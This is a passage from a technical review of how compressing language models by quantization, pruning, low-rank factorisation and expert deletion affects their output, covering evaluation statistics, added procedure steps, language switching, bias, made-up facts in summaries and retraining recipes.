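|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat | 6.38 | 6.02 | 6.38 |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 6.52 | 6.44 | 6.86 |
| Llama-2 70B chat | 7.43 | 6.80 | 7.23 |
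| Yi-6B chat | 6.19 | 5.75 | 6.10 |
| Yi-34B chat | 7.39 | 7.05 | 7.34 |

One 8-bit version of the 13B model scored 0.35 points above the original, and a 4-bit version scored 0.29 above it. Dutta and colleagues reasonably attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's scoring. But noise can lower scores as much as it raises them, so it might also explain why one 8-bit version of the 70B model scored 0.37 points below its original.

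The better argument for real damage is that all 16 quantized versions of the 70B and Yi models scored below their originals, but it is weaker than it looks because the versions of each model are compared with the same single score. If an original scored high by chance, all of its versions would seem worse. Scoring a second set of answers from each original would have shown how large this effect is.

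Dutta and colleagues also read the 70B model's answers and found problems on about 30 questions. When told to give phone ratings as letters instead of numbers, the 4-bit model turned 8.2 into a B and 8.0 into a B+. When told to rewrite text so that every sentence started with an A, it capitalised the second word of each sentence. These are clear mistakes, and the researchers describe a steady decline from the original to the 8-bit and then the 4-bit model. But they call their reading subjective, and it is based on one answer per model.

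*KV-CoRE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested low-rank compression of the keys and values, the vectors that attention stores for every earlier token. A GPT judge compared the original and compressed models' answers to 100 instructions and decided whether each pair was roughly equal in quality. The share of pairs judged roughly equal fell smoothly as the rank was reduced, including over a range in which perplexity hardly changed.

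This is good evidence that perplexity misses a gradual loss of quality in generated text. It isn't evidence about meaning, because the judge's instructions were to accept any two reasonable answers and penalise those that were empty, irrelevant or nonsensical. A compressed model that confidently called the unsafe bridge safe could pass. The sample of one hundred prompts is also small. If the judge accepts 80% of the pairs, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the overall trend is more reliable than the difference between two neighbouring settings.

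Sampling the models' answers with the same random numbers can make a judge's comparisons more sensitive. Corvelo Benz and colleagues showed this with Llama-3.1-8B and several smaller or quantized models. GPT-4o compared the models' answers to 500 questions, each with ten random seeds. With separate random numbers, the original Llama-3.1-8B won 38.6% of its comparisons with the other models and its 8-bit version won 38.3%, too close to separate them. With shared numbers, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first.

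Both win rates fell because shared draws produce more ties. Suppose the original gives the better of two answers 70% of the time and the compressed model 60% of the time. With separate draws, the original wins 28% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.4) and the compressed model wins 18% (0.6 × 0.3). With shared draws, the original wins 10% and the compressed model never wins. The gap is 10 points either way, but shared draws remove the wins that came from luck. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the ties and its sampling method.

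### Paired statistics and the number of prompts

Because both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator should compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose each answers 1,000 questions, and the original gets 70% right. Only the original is right on 15 questions, and only the compressed model is right on 5, so accuracy has fallen by one percentage point. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about two points, and the drop looks like noise.

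Kübler and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the 20 questions out of 1,000 on which the models differ. If compression did no net harm, each of these would be equally likely to favor either model. The chance of 15 or more of the 20 going against the compressed model would then be 2.1%, so the drop is probably real.

Their formula for the power of the test also gives the number of prompts to plan for. With a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop,

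N ≈ 6.2 · (flip rate) / (drop)²

| Answers that flip | To detect a 5-point drop | 2-point drop | 1-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 prompts | 1,500 | 6,200 |
| 20% | 500 prompts | 3,100 | 12,400 |

A higher flip rate calls for more prompts because flips in opposite directions make the net change harder to detect. With 100 prompts and a flip rate of 10%, the test would reliably detect only drops of about 8 points or more. Sampling more answers to the same prompt gives a better estimate of how the models behave on that prompt, but it doesn't replace testing more prompts. For scores that aren't just right or wrong, such as a judge's marks out of ten, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with the differences that arise when the two models' labels are shuffled.

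They applied the test to several altered versions of Llama-3.1 8B. It flagged none of the unchanged models, which they had only rerun or moved to other hardware. Two 8-bit versions flipped almost the same share of answers, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first kept its accuracy while the second lost a clearly significant 0.8 points. A version with two zeros in every four weights, which its makers had also retrained by distillation, flipped 21% of its answers and lost 2.6 points of accuracy.

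Kübler and colleagues conclude that flips are a poor test of a compressed model, partly because unchanged models flip too. This is right for testing whether the model got worse. But to test whether it still behaves like the original, its flips can be compared with those in their reruns of unchanged models. The first 8-bit version flipped at least three times as many answers as any of the unchanged models did, so its behaviour had drifted even though its score had not.

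They also suggest a way to use fewer prompts. They ran the original model ten times at a low temperature on a 12,000-question test, then dropped the questions it got right every time or never. This removed almost half of the questions but kept 86–89% of the flips in two quantized models. The shorter test is good for detecting a change, but it overstates how common changes are. One model's flip rate was 21% on the full test and 31% on the shorter one.

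The coin-toss test also works for changes of meaning if the evaluator measures sampling variation on every prompt. The evaluator draws two answers from the original model and one from the compressed model, then checks whether the first original answer means the same as each of the other two. If compression changed nothing, the compressed answer should be the only mismatch about as often as the second original answer is. Suppose that over 500 prompts, only the compressed answer differs on 60 and only the second original answer differs on 35. Without any drift, the chance of a split this uneven toward the compressed model is below 1%. The difference of 25 prompts means that the compressed model changes the meaning about 5 percentage points more often than resampling the original does.

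## What false or unwanted content appears in fluent output, and does the compression method matter?

A count of changed meanings doesn't show what kind of mistake a compressed model makes. For example, a model following written instructions might leave out a step or add one that doesn't belong. An added step is easy to miss because the list of steps still reads well.

### Steps that don't belong

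Kennedy and Kennedy (2026) measured how often compressed models add steps when listing a procedure in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*. They built 24 artificial operating procedures, each with ten ordered steps and an eleventh that applies only under a certain condition. Each prompt contains the procedure to follow and an irrelevant one, and the model has to list the exact steps of the first. They asked about each procedure once with the system in maintenance mode and once out of it, using three random seeds, for a total of 144 queries per model.

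A listed step counts as invented if it appears in the study's collection of procedures but not in the procedure the model should follow. The study compared low-rank models, made by truncating the SVD of each matrix, with models pruned by weight size. The table shows the change from the original model.

| Model | Compression | Perplexity relative to original | Invented steps added per query | 95% interval |
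|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Low-rank, lighter | 1.069 | 1.73 | 1.08 to 2.42 |
| Mistral-7B | Low-rank, heavier | 1.201 | 2.93 | 2.15 to 3.75 |
| Mistral-7B | Pruned | 1.176 | −0.15 | −0.38 to 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | Low-rank | 1.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pruned | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0 to 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, lighter | 1.089 | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, heavier | 1.290 | 1.29 | 0.74 to 1.88 |
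| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruned | 1.289 | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.13 |

Kennedy and Kennedy treat 1.15 times the original model's perplexity as the usual limit for accepting a compressed model. The lighter low-rank Mistral was well within that limit but added 1.73 wrong steps per query. The pruned Mistral added none, even though its perplexity was higher. The low-rank Llama added about 18 times as many wrong steps as the pruned Llama, at almost equal perplexity. The effect in Qwen was much smaller, about one extra step in every five queries.

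Most of the steps counted as "invented" are probably copied from the wrong procedure, so the word is slightly misleading. A step counts only if it matches something in the collection, as a step copied from the second procedure would, which means the count leaves out steps the model made up in its own words. Copied steps could be just as harmful in practice. For example, a model asked how to restart a server might include a step from the instructions for erasing it.

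### Structured error and a screen for it

Kennedy and Kennedy attribute the difference to the structure of the error. Truncating an SVD removes whole patterns from a matrix, while pruning removes scattered weights. In their account, the damage depends on the error's degree of structure multiplied by its size. They report that quantization could lower MMLU scores without adding steps, while low-rank compression did the reverse. They don't explain why a structured error should make a model mix up two procedures in particular.

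They turn this explanation into a screen that requires only the weights. If ΔWₜ is the change that compression makes to matrix t, the two statistics are

structure = Σₜ (σ₁² + … + σ₈²) / Σₜ ‖ΔWₜ‖²

size = Σₜ ‖ΔWₜ‖² / Σₜ ‖Wₜ‖²

where σ₁ to σ₈ are the eight largest singular values of ΔWₜ, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Structure is the share of the squared error that lies in its eight strongest patterns, and size compares the squared error with the squared weights. A model fails the screen if its structure is above 0.7% and its size is above 1%.

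| Model | Structure | Size | Screen | Invented-steps test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, low-rank, lighter | 0.80% | 1.59% | Fail | Fail |
| Mistral, low-rank, heavier | 0.79% | 3.10% | Fail | Fail |
| Mistral, pruned | 0.54% | 3.19% | Pass | Pass |
| Llama, low-rank, lighter | 0.90% | 0.65% | Pass | Pass |
| Llama, low-rank, heavier | 0.90% | 1.21% | Fail | Fail |
| Llama, pruned | 0.60% | 0.73% | Pass | Pass |

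The screen classifies all six models correctly, but Kennedy and Kennedy fitted the thresholds to these same six models. Each threshold also depends on a single case, because without the structure threshold the screen would misclassify only the pruned Mistral, and without the size threshold, only the lighter low-rank Llama. The differences in structure are also small. An error spread evenly over 1,000 patterns would have a structure of 0.8%, so even the low-rank errors are far from concentrated.

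Quantization fits the explanation less well. A moderately quantized model passed the invented-steps test, but it failed when its error was about as large as that of a failing low-rank model, adding 0.10 steps per query (interval 0.03 to 0.20). So a large enough error may cause the problem even without the structure of a truncated SVD. The pass and fail labels are also inconsistent, because the pruned Llama counts as a pass even though it added 0.07 steps and its interval also excludes zero.

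The screen would also reject a Llama model with half of its weights pruned, a very common setting. Kennedy and Kennedy did not test whether such a model adds steps.

### How much the experiment supports

Only Mistral clearly supports the paper's main claim, that compressed models from three families pass the usual checks and still invent steps. The paper's table counts Qwen as within the limit, but its perplexity ratio of 1.17 exceeds the limit of 1.15, and its results come from a smaller version of the test with 12 procedures. The low-rank Llama that stayed within the limit did not clearly add any steps. The one that did had a ratio of 1.29, so a perplexity check would have flagged it.

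The text describes the pruned Mistral as matched to the lighter low-rank model, but their perplexity ratios are 1.176 and 1.069, respectively. This mismatch doesn't weaken the comparison much, because the pruned model did better despite its higher perplexity.

The fidelity check is less convincing. A low-rank Qwen3-8B did well on it but still added 0.64 wrong steps per query. The check apparently compared it with another low-rank version, in which the compression was spread over the matrices at random. The result therefore shows only that it was the better of two compressed models, not that it was close to the original.

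All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the only task is artificial. The low-rank models were made with a simple form of SVD, so the results may not apply to methods such as SVD-LLM, which take the inputs into account. Nobody seems to have published a replication yet. The contrast between low-rank compression and pruning is large enough in Mistral and Llama to take seriously, but the screen needs testing on models that weren't used to set its thresholds.

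The comparison also depends on what is held equal. *LowRankArena* (2026) compared low-rank compression with structured pruning on Llama-3.1-8B at matched compression ratios, without retraining. The two approaches had similar multiple-choice scores, but at high compression, several low-rank methods had far worse perplexity on web text. Choosing between models of equal size would therefore involve a different trade-off from the one in the invented-steps experiment.

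### An English opening in another language

Some fluent errors appear only in certain languages. Rasymas and Kvedaras asked their mixture-of-experts models for one or two sentences about a web domain in one of 17 languages. The prompt is in English and tells the model to begin with "This domain is", which a correct answer translates into the requested language. Compressed versions of Qwen3-30B often copied the English words and then switched languages, as in "This domain adalah..." for Indonesian. The table covers the requests in languages other than English.

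| Version of Qwen3-30B | English opening, then requested language | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| A quarter of experts deleted | 11.5% | 0.2% |
| A quarter of experts merged | 39.6% | 2.4% |
| Half of experts deleted | 17.0% | 6.7% |
| Half of experts merged | 23.2% | 10.0% |

Merging a quarter of the experts caused more than three times as many English openings as deleting them. With half the experts merged, fewer answers had English openings, but more were in the wrong language altogether, usually English. The original Nemotron, the other model in the study, already answered 14.0% of these requests in the wrong language, and deleting half of its experts raised this to 25.4%.

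A test in English would not have revealed the problem. With a quarter of the experts merged, 97.7% of Qwen's English answers were still acceptable, compared with 98.2% for the original. When its answers in other languages avoided these two faults, 94.4% were acceptable, compared with 95.8% for the original. Rasymas and Kvedaras calculate that English openings account for 92.3% of the merged model's loss in these languages, but only 37.3% of the loss when experts are deleted instead. At least 68% of their calibration text was English, which may have contributed, but they can't separate its effect from that of the task.

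### Less toxic text and more biased answers

A compressed model's safety score can improve because its output has become less coherent. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) pruned and quantized Llama-2 models and versions trained to follow instructions. They gave the models prompts likely to produce toxic text and scored the continuations with a classifier. Toxicity fell as pruning increased, apparently because the models stopped writing proper English. With pruning by weight size, it dropped almost to zero when the output was no longer language. Toxicity scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also checks how much of the text is coherent.

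On questions where the model had to choose between people from different groups, however, Xu and colleagues found that bias stayed level or rose with pruning, except when they pruned by weight size. The average also obscured changes for particular groups. In an 8-bit version of Llama-2-13B, the bias score rose by 9.4 points for age but fell by 1.2 for combinations of race and gender. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found less toxicity but more stereotyping after quantization.

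*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) studied pruning in more detail, using 12,148 questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. For example, a question might ask which of two people, one old and one young, was bad with computers, when the text doesn't say. The options are the stereotyped person, the other person and "unknown", which is the correct answer.

Removing half of Mistral-7B's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity by only 3.5%, but raised its share of stereotyped answers from 28.2% to 51.9%. Perplexity rose more in the other two models, by 47% in Gemma-2-9B and 28% in Phi-3.5-mini, but their shares of stereotyped answers hardly changed.

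At 70% sparsity, stereotyped answers increased in all three models. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how often the model chose the stereotyped person when it named anyone.

| Model | Version | "Unknown" | Stereotyped answers | Stereotyped, when naming someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 92.9% | 6.5% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Pruned | 33.7% | 33.2% | 50% |
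| Mistral-7B | Original | 60.5% | 28.2% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | Pruned | 26.5% | 40.5% | 55% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Original | 79.8% | 14.9% | 74% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Pruned | 27.0% | 38.1% | 52% |

The pruned models named one of the two people much more often, but their choice between them was close to random. Gemma's answers were spread almost evenly over the three options, as random guessing would produce. A user would see many more stereotyped answers, but at 70% the increase comes mainly from a failure to answer "unknown", not from a stronger preference for the stereotype.

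Mistral at 50% sparsity is different because it named someone more often than the original did without losing its preference for the stereotyped person. Rath and Maliakkal report that "unknown" answers decline steadily with sparsity, so at 50% they should still make up at least 26.5%. If so, the model chose the stereotyped person in at least 71% of the cases where it named someone, which is about the same as the original or more.

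A similar change could produce false facts. In another task, Rasymas and Kvedaras asked models to extract a company's brand name from a description. Merging half of Qwen's experts raised the share of answers that gave a brand from 87.2% to 95.2%, and accuracy also rose. But every test description contained a brand, while about a quarter of real requests don't. For those requests, the merged model could give brand names that aren't in the description. Nemotron, by contrast, gave a brand less often.

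Rath and Maliakkal's results for Phi contradict their conclusion that pruning methods which preserve perplexity better are more dangerous. Pruning half of Phi's weights by size raised the share of stereotyped answers to about a third, whereas Wanda left it at 14.4%. Pruning by size also raised the share in Mistral, to about 41%, although the same method added no wrong steps when Kennedy and Kennedy used it more lightly on a Mistral model. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that pruning is generally safer than low-rank compression. The method can also matter in another way, as *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) modifies SparseGPT to try to limit bias while it prunes.

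Low-rank methods also differ from one another. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, compressed LLaMA-2-13B with three of them and had the models predict people's incomes from census records. BASEL kept the differences between groups close to the original model's, while the other two methods noticeably increased them. All three compressed models also got worse at judging whether everyday actions are wrong, by up to 40% when the prompt contained no examples.

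The low-rank models output fewer email addresses than the original did from a set of real emails that is common in training data. But when a prompt contained personal details followed by a request for them, these models usually disclosed the details more often than the original. Asante and colleagues attribute this increase to damaged safety mechanisms. That is doubtful, because they compressed the base version of LLaMA-2, which has had no specific training in refusing requests.

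### Made-up facts in summaries

Pruning can also reduce false content. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which people compared original and pruned models' summaries of 100 news articles. The pruned models had two of every four weights set to zero. The table shows how many times the readers judged each model's summary the worse of the two.

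| Problem | Llama-2-7B, original | Llama-2-7B, pruned | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More unsupported content | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| More important omissions | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| More repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The reduction in unsupported content is clear for Llama and negligible for Mistral. Chrysostomou and colleagues found that pruned models reused more of the article's wording, and that more reuse went with a lower estimated risk of made-up content. They suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge, so the model relies more on the supplied text. This agrees with LLM-KICK's finding that recall declines before the use of supplied text. The readers still judged the pruned summaries to match the articles less well overall, despite their having fewer false statements.

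Copying is safe only if everything in the prompt is relevant. In the invented-steps test, a model that copies from the wrong procedure fails. Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found a similar contrast when they deleted experts from four models and tested them on medical texts. Summaries of single clinical trials often remained reliable even with 75% of the experts removed, but summaries that combined several scientific papers got worse with fewer experts removed. With half of Nemotron 3 Nano's experts removed, the share of these combined summaries with unsupported content rose from 20.1% to 44.7%, as judged by three models, while word overlap and BERTScore barely changed.

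The choice of experts to delete also made a large difference. In one test, the model is given a medical question along with a randomly chosen suggested answer, and is scored on whether it still answers correctly. With half of its experts removed, Qwen3-30B answered 47.2% of these questions correctly when the deletion method was based on how each expert affected the hidden state, but 20.7% when it was based only on the size of the experts' outputs.

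Shorter summaries can make a damaged model look more truthful. When Yamaguchi and colleagues increased the share of deleted experts in Qwen3.6 from 50% to 75%, the judges said its summary had more unsupported content than the original's in 20.4% of comparisons, down from 50.7%. But its summaries now averaged only 97 words, compared with 205 for the original model, and left out much more. When the judges rated each summary separately, the share with unsupported content rose from 11.9% to 17.9%.

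Even light compression can cause a serious error in an otherwise good summary. With a quarter of its experts removed, Qwen3 changed a concentration from nanograms to milligrams per millilitre, making it a million times higher. Two of the three judges rated the summary as faithful. One example doesn't show how often such errors happen, but an average score is unlikely to reveal one.

Compressed models that look equally damaged on one overall score can therefore make different kinds of error, and none of these studies identifies a compression method that avoids all of them. The test has to include the content that the use depends on, such as doses and units for medical summaries, a second procedure for a model that follows instructions, and every language people will use the model in.

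## Does retraining bring back the original's behaviour or only its fluency?

People who compress a model often retrain it before using it, and this removes much of the visible damage. Li and colleagues removed half the parameters of LLaMA2-7B, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 instructions with answers. Fine-tuning lowered its perplexity from 60.89 to 26.26, compared with 12.19 for the original. The model had written "Mars are currently exploring Earth" before fine-tuning, but afterwards it wrote a full paragraph of orderly, dated sentences about Mars missions.

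Many of the model's claims are false. It writes that the US Air Force, NASA and the European Space Agency have explored Mars since 1953, but neither NASA nor the European Space Agency existed then. It says the Spirit rover landed in 2007 and returned to Earth in 2011, but Spirit landed in 2004 and is still on Mars. A few sentences later, it calls a rover that landed in 2013 the first spacecraft to explore the planet. These errors are easier to believe than the earlier nonsense, which any reader would have noticed.

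Fine-tuning worked better on the version with 20% removed. That model now writes about the Curiosity rover instead of producing the pep talk, and it gives the right landing date, August 2012.

### The original changes too

Li and colleagues also gave the uncompressed models the same fine-tuning, which is a useful control. The fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B keeps its first sentence about Mars word for word, then continues differently, describing the Perseverance rover already at work in a crater and discussing astronauts' health. LLaMA-7B changes more. Its text about AI and writing originally moved on to painting and music, but after fine-tuning it moves on to medicine, finance and marketing. The fine-tuned Vicuna-7B uses the phrase "freshly powdered slopes" three times in one sentence, while the original used a similar phrase once.

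Retraining can therefore cause drift by itself, although with one text per model, some of these differences may be ordinary sampling variation. A fair test needs four models: the original, the fine-tuned original, the compressed model and the retrained compressed model.

Suppose a reader judges whether pairs of answers make the same main point.

| Pair of answers | Same main point |
|---|---|
| Two from the original | 70% |
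| Original and fine-tuned original | 58% |
| Original and compressed | 40% |
| Original and retrained compressed | 52% |

Retraining brought the compressed model closer to the original, from 40% to 52%. It is still 18 points below the sampling baseline, but the same training left the uncompressed model 12 points below that baseline too. A further comparison, between the retrained compressed model and the fine-tuned original, would show how much of the remaining drift comes from compression, since both had the same training.

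Li and colleagues print texts from all four models but omit the fine-tuned original from their tables of scores, which makes some results hard to interpret. Vicuna-7B with 10% removed had a perplexity of 15.87 after fine-tuning, better than the original's 16.24, but the original might have improved just as much if fine-tuned too. For LLaMA-7B with 20% removed, fine-tuning raised perplexity from 15.69 to 16.35 but raised average accuracy by 1.2 points.

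### Four ways to retrain

Retraining recipes differ in where the training text comes from and what the compressed model learns from it.

| Recipe | Who writes the text | What the compressed model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | People or another model | The next token |
| The original's own answers | The original | The next token |
| Matching probabilities on fixed text | People or another model | The original's probabilities |
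| Matching probabilities on generated text | The compressed model | The original's probabilities |

Suppose that at some position the original gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "thus" 0.3 and "hence" 0.1. An answer sampled from the original has only one of these words at that position, so a compressed model trained on sampled answers would need many of them to learn the proportions. A compressed model trained to match the original's probabilities gets all three numbers from a single example.

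The last recipe also avoids the mismatch between training on fixed text and generating freely, because it uses the original's probabilities to correct the compressed model at every position the model reaches when generating.

Of the four recipes, only ordinary fine-tuning trains a model towards something other than the original. The other three train it to match the original, so they would leave an uncompressed model almost unchanged. They should therefore cause less drift of their own, which makes the fine-tuned original less important as a control for them.

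### Training on the original's answers

Shrestha and colleagues tested the second recipe on four models with a quarter of their layers deleted. They had each original model answer the prompts in an instruction dataset, then trained its pruned version on those answers. They report retention, which is the pruned model's score as a share of the original's, averaged over several tests.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, retention on seven multiple-choice tests was 91.4% after training on the original's answers to the Alpaca prompts and 65.5% after training on the answers supplied with Alpaca. On four generation tasks, the best retention was only 63.4%, from a second version trained on the original's answers to prompts from Dolci, a newer dataset. Training on the answers supplied with Dolci gave 32.2%.

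The second version retained 90.3% on multiple choice, so the gap between recognising answers and writing them also exists within one model. Guessing inflates the 90.3% somewhat, and by the published scores this version kept about 84% of the original's points above chance. Llama was also the best case, as the other three models retained between 42% and 47% on generation with the same pruning method and prompts.

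More than half of the improvement on generation came from one task, summarising news articles. Llama retained 6.8% of its summary score after training on Dolci's answers and 75.4% after training on the original model's answers. Summaries had held up well when Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, so Dolci's answers may have taught the model a style that scores badly on this task. Without the summaries, retention still rose substantially, from 41% to 59%.

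In another experiment, they trained all the weights of three pruned models on the original models' answers to GSM8K's training problems, eight per problem. Llama's accuracy on the test problems rose from 0.9% to a peak of 51.5%, against 79.3% for the original. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2% (original 89.4%), and Mistral's reached only 11.3% (original 46.1%).

Shrestha and colleagues describe this setting as favourable to recovery, because the models were trained on the same kind of problem as the test. But the 51.5% is not an upper limit on what retraining can recover. Llama scored 60.1% on GSM8K when trained on Dolci prompts, even though that version used a lighter training method and a general set of prompts. Mistral also did better with Dolci.

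Much more training might help, but the available evidence is hard to interpret. Minitron is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers removed, which was then trained on about 94 billion tokens to match the original's probabilities. After Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further with their own recipe, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on the programming test MBPP+, which they report as 49.2% and 34.3% of the original's scores.

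Shrestha and colleagues treat the Minitron case only as suggestive. Minitron lost twice as large a share of its layers as their own models did, and its makers chose which layers to remove differently. Minitron's makers also reported better results after further training in mathematics, programming and following instructions, but the public version did not have this training. The percentages imply that the original scored 48.6% on GSM8K, so the comparison is apparently with the base Llama model, not the instruction-tuned one, which scored 79.3%.

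### Training on the compressed model's own text

Zhang and colleagues compared all four recipes on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with nine of its 36 layers removed. In the fourth recipe, the pruned model answers a prompt, and the original then computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer. Training reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' probabilities, counting the original's 100 most probable tokens separately and all the others as one.

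Early in training, most answers end in loops, and the model learns little from them. ShortOPD, Zhang and colleagues' version of the recipe, therefore adjusts the maximum answer length. It starts with a limit of 2,048 tokens and lowers it while more than 45% of answers loop. It raises the limit again once fewer than 20% loop and more than 10% reach the limit without looping.

| Version | Generation, average of eight tasks | Multiple choice, average of four tests |
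|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Pruned | 5.7 | 45.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.2 | 74.9 |
| The original's own answers | 28.6 | 70.8 |
| Matching on fixed text | 30.5 | 74.4 |
| Matching on generated text (ShortOPD) | 48.5 | 67.6 |

ShortOPD brought the generation average back to about two thirds of the original's, or 62% after subtracting the 5 points that even useless text earns on this scale. Multiple-choice scores rank the four recipes in almost the opposite order from generation scores. Ordinary fine-tuning scores best on multiple choice and worst on generation, so anyone who chose a recipe by multiple choice would get the model that writes worst.

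The changing length limit saves time but doesn't explain ShortOPD's higher score. With a fixed limit of 2,048 tokens, the same training scored about a point higher and took 11.1 hours instead of 8.5. Some of ShortOPD's advantage may come from training on more text, because it used eight answers per prompt and the other recipes apparently used one. Its lead was also smaller when Zhang and colleagues narrowed the model's layers instead of deleting them, with ShortOPD scoring 51.5 and matching on fixed text scoring 43.7.

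Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, did little to bring back answers that pruning had made less likely but not removed. Zhang and colleagues trained a pruned 4B model with two such methods on mathematics and programming problems, and it solved at most 0.9% of GSM8K afterwards. ShortOPD reached 58.7% with the same prompts. A model that almost never writes a correct solution is rarely rewarded, so it has very little to learn from.

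Summarisation recovered much better than question answering. On a scale from 1 to 10, the judge gave ShortOPD's summaries 7.9, compared with 8.9 for the original's, but gave its answers to questions 2.0, compared with 4.4. Training for three times as long raised the overall average to 55.4 but the question-answering score only to 2.2. If those questions mostly test recall, this kind of retraining restores little of the factual knowledge that pruning damaged.

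Recovery also depended on which subjects the training prompts covered. Zhang and colleagues removed one subject at a time and replaced its prompts with an equal number from the others. Without mathematics prompts, accuracy on GSM8K was 8.0% instead of 62.7%. Without programming prompts, the model solved 0.6% of HumanEval problems instead of 43.9%. An ability left out of the prompts would probably remain damaged, even if the model wrote fluently about the subject.

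### Fewer loops at a higher perplexity

Lee and colleagues designed two training methods specifically to reduce loops. Both add a term to the training loss.

FOCUS changes the probabilities that the compressed model tries to match. If the original gives a token the probability q, FOCUS weights it by

w = q^β + (1 − q)^γ

When both exponents are above 1, tokens to which the original assigns very high or very low probability get the most weight. This is meant to stop the compressed model from choosing the unlikely tokens that can start a loop.

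RePAIR uses pairs of continuations. When the pruned model starts to loop, the original continues the same text from just before the loop. The loss for each pair is

max(0, m + ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻)

where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average negative log-probabilities that the pruned model gives to the original's continuation and to the loop. The loss reaches zero once the loop is less likely than the good continuation by the margin m. About 4,000 pairs were nearly as effective as the full set of 12,000.

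Lee and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B after removing 25% of its width. They started from fine-tuning on Alpaca combined with matching the original's probabilities.

| Training | Looping texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the original's probabilities | 7.3% | 21.69 |
| The same with RePAIR | 2.2% | 22.05 |
| FOCUS | 1.7% | 22.32 |
| FOCUS with RePAIR | 0.6% | 23.12 |

Using both methods removed more than 90% of the loops and raised perplexity by 6.6%. On Llama-2-13B, they eliminated the few loops that remained after ordinary matching, but raised perplexity by 11.5%. That increase may be acceptable for a model that has to write long texts. Despite the reduction in loops, a language model judge rated FOCUS no better than ordinary matching, with each winning 40.1% of comparisons. FOCUS with RePAIR did slightly better than FOCUS alone, winning 41.4% of comparisons and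 losing 36.0%.

The unpruned model looped in 5.9% of sampled texts and the retrained model in 0.6%, although the unpruned model's texts were twice as long. The retrained model may therefore loop less often than the original, which would be an improvement in quality but still drift.

FOCUS also has a target that differs from the original, so a compressed model that matched the target perfectly would still differ slightly from the original. With both exponents set to 2, the probabilities of "so", "thus" and "hence" in the earlier example would change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14.

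Lee and colleagues checked how closely the retrained models matched the original's probabilities. At each position in 200 of the original's answers, they measured the share of tokens in the original's nucleus (p = 0.9) that were also in the retrained model's nucleus. This share was substantially higher with FOCUS than with ordinary matching.

However, the retrained model's nucleus also grew, from an average of 149 tokens to 202. A larger nucleus will usually include more of the original's tokens, and one that held the whole vocabulary would score 100%. The higher agreement might therefore mean only that FOCUS spreads probability over more tokens. The correlation between the two models' probabilities for the least likely tokens also improved, which is better evidence, but those tokens seldom affect what a model writes. Total variation would have settled the question, because it increases when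 probability moves to tokens to which the original gives little probability.

### Fitting the factorisation to generated text

*GA-SVD* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) fits the factorisation to text generated by the compressed model, rather than repairing a low-rank model afterwards. An SVD-LLM version of the model first generates up to 512 tokens in response to each of 256 prompts, and the original scores the same text. The method then calculates, for each layer, how strongly an error in each output would affect the KL divergence between the two models.

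If compression changes a layer's weights by ΔW, they estimate the resulting increase in divergence as

½ · Tr( Σₛ · ΔW · Σₓ · ΔWᵀ )

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, Σₓ describes the inputs, and Σₛ describes how sensitive the divergence is to each output. The factorisation keeps the patterns that make this estimate as small as possible. A search then moves rank from one matrix to another over 100 rounds and uses KL divergence to choose the best allocation.

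The table gives accuracy on GSM8K with 20% compression.

| Model | Original | SVD-LLM | GA-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 14.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.2% | 11.6% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.0% | 31.2% | 63.1% |

GA-SVD beat SVD-LLM every time, and by a wide margin on the larger models, but even the 32B model lost more than a quarter of its accuracy. On Mistral, the best competing method reached 17.8%, so GA-SVD's advantage was small.

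It is also unclear how much the generated text contributed. When Tang and colleagues left out the generation-aware step but kept the search, Mistral's GSM8K score fell only from 18.5% to 18.1%, about five problems out of 1,319. Its HumanEval score fell by 1.6 points, compared with 4.0 points when they left out the search. At least on Mistral, how rank is allocated seems to matter more for programming than where the text comes from.

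### Recovered scores and closeness to the original

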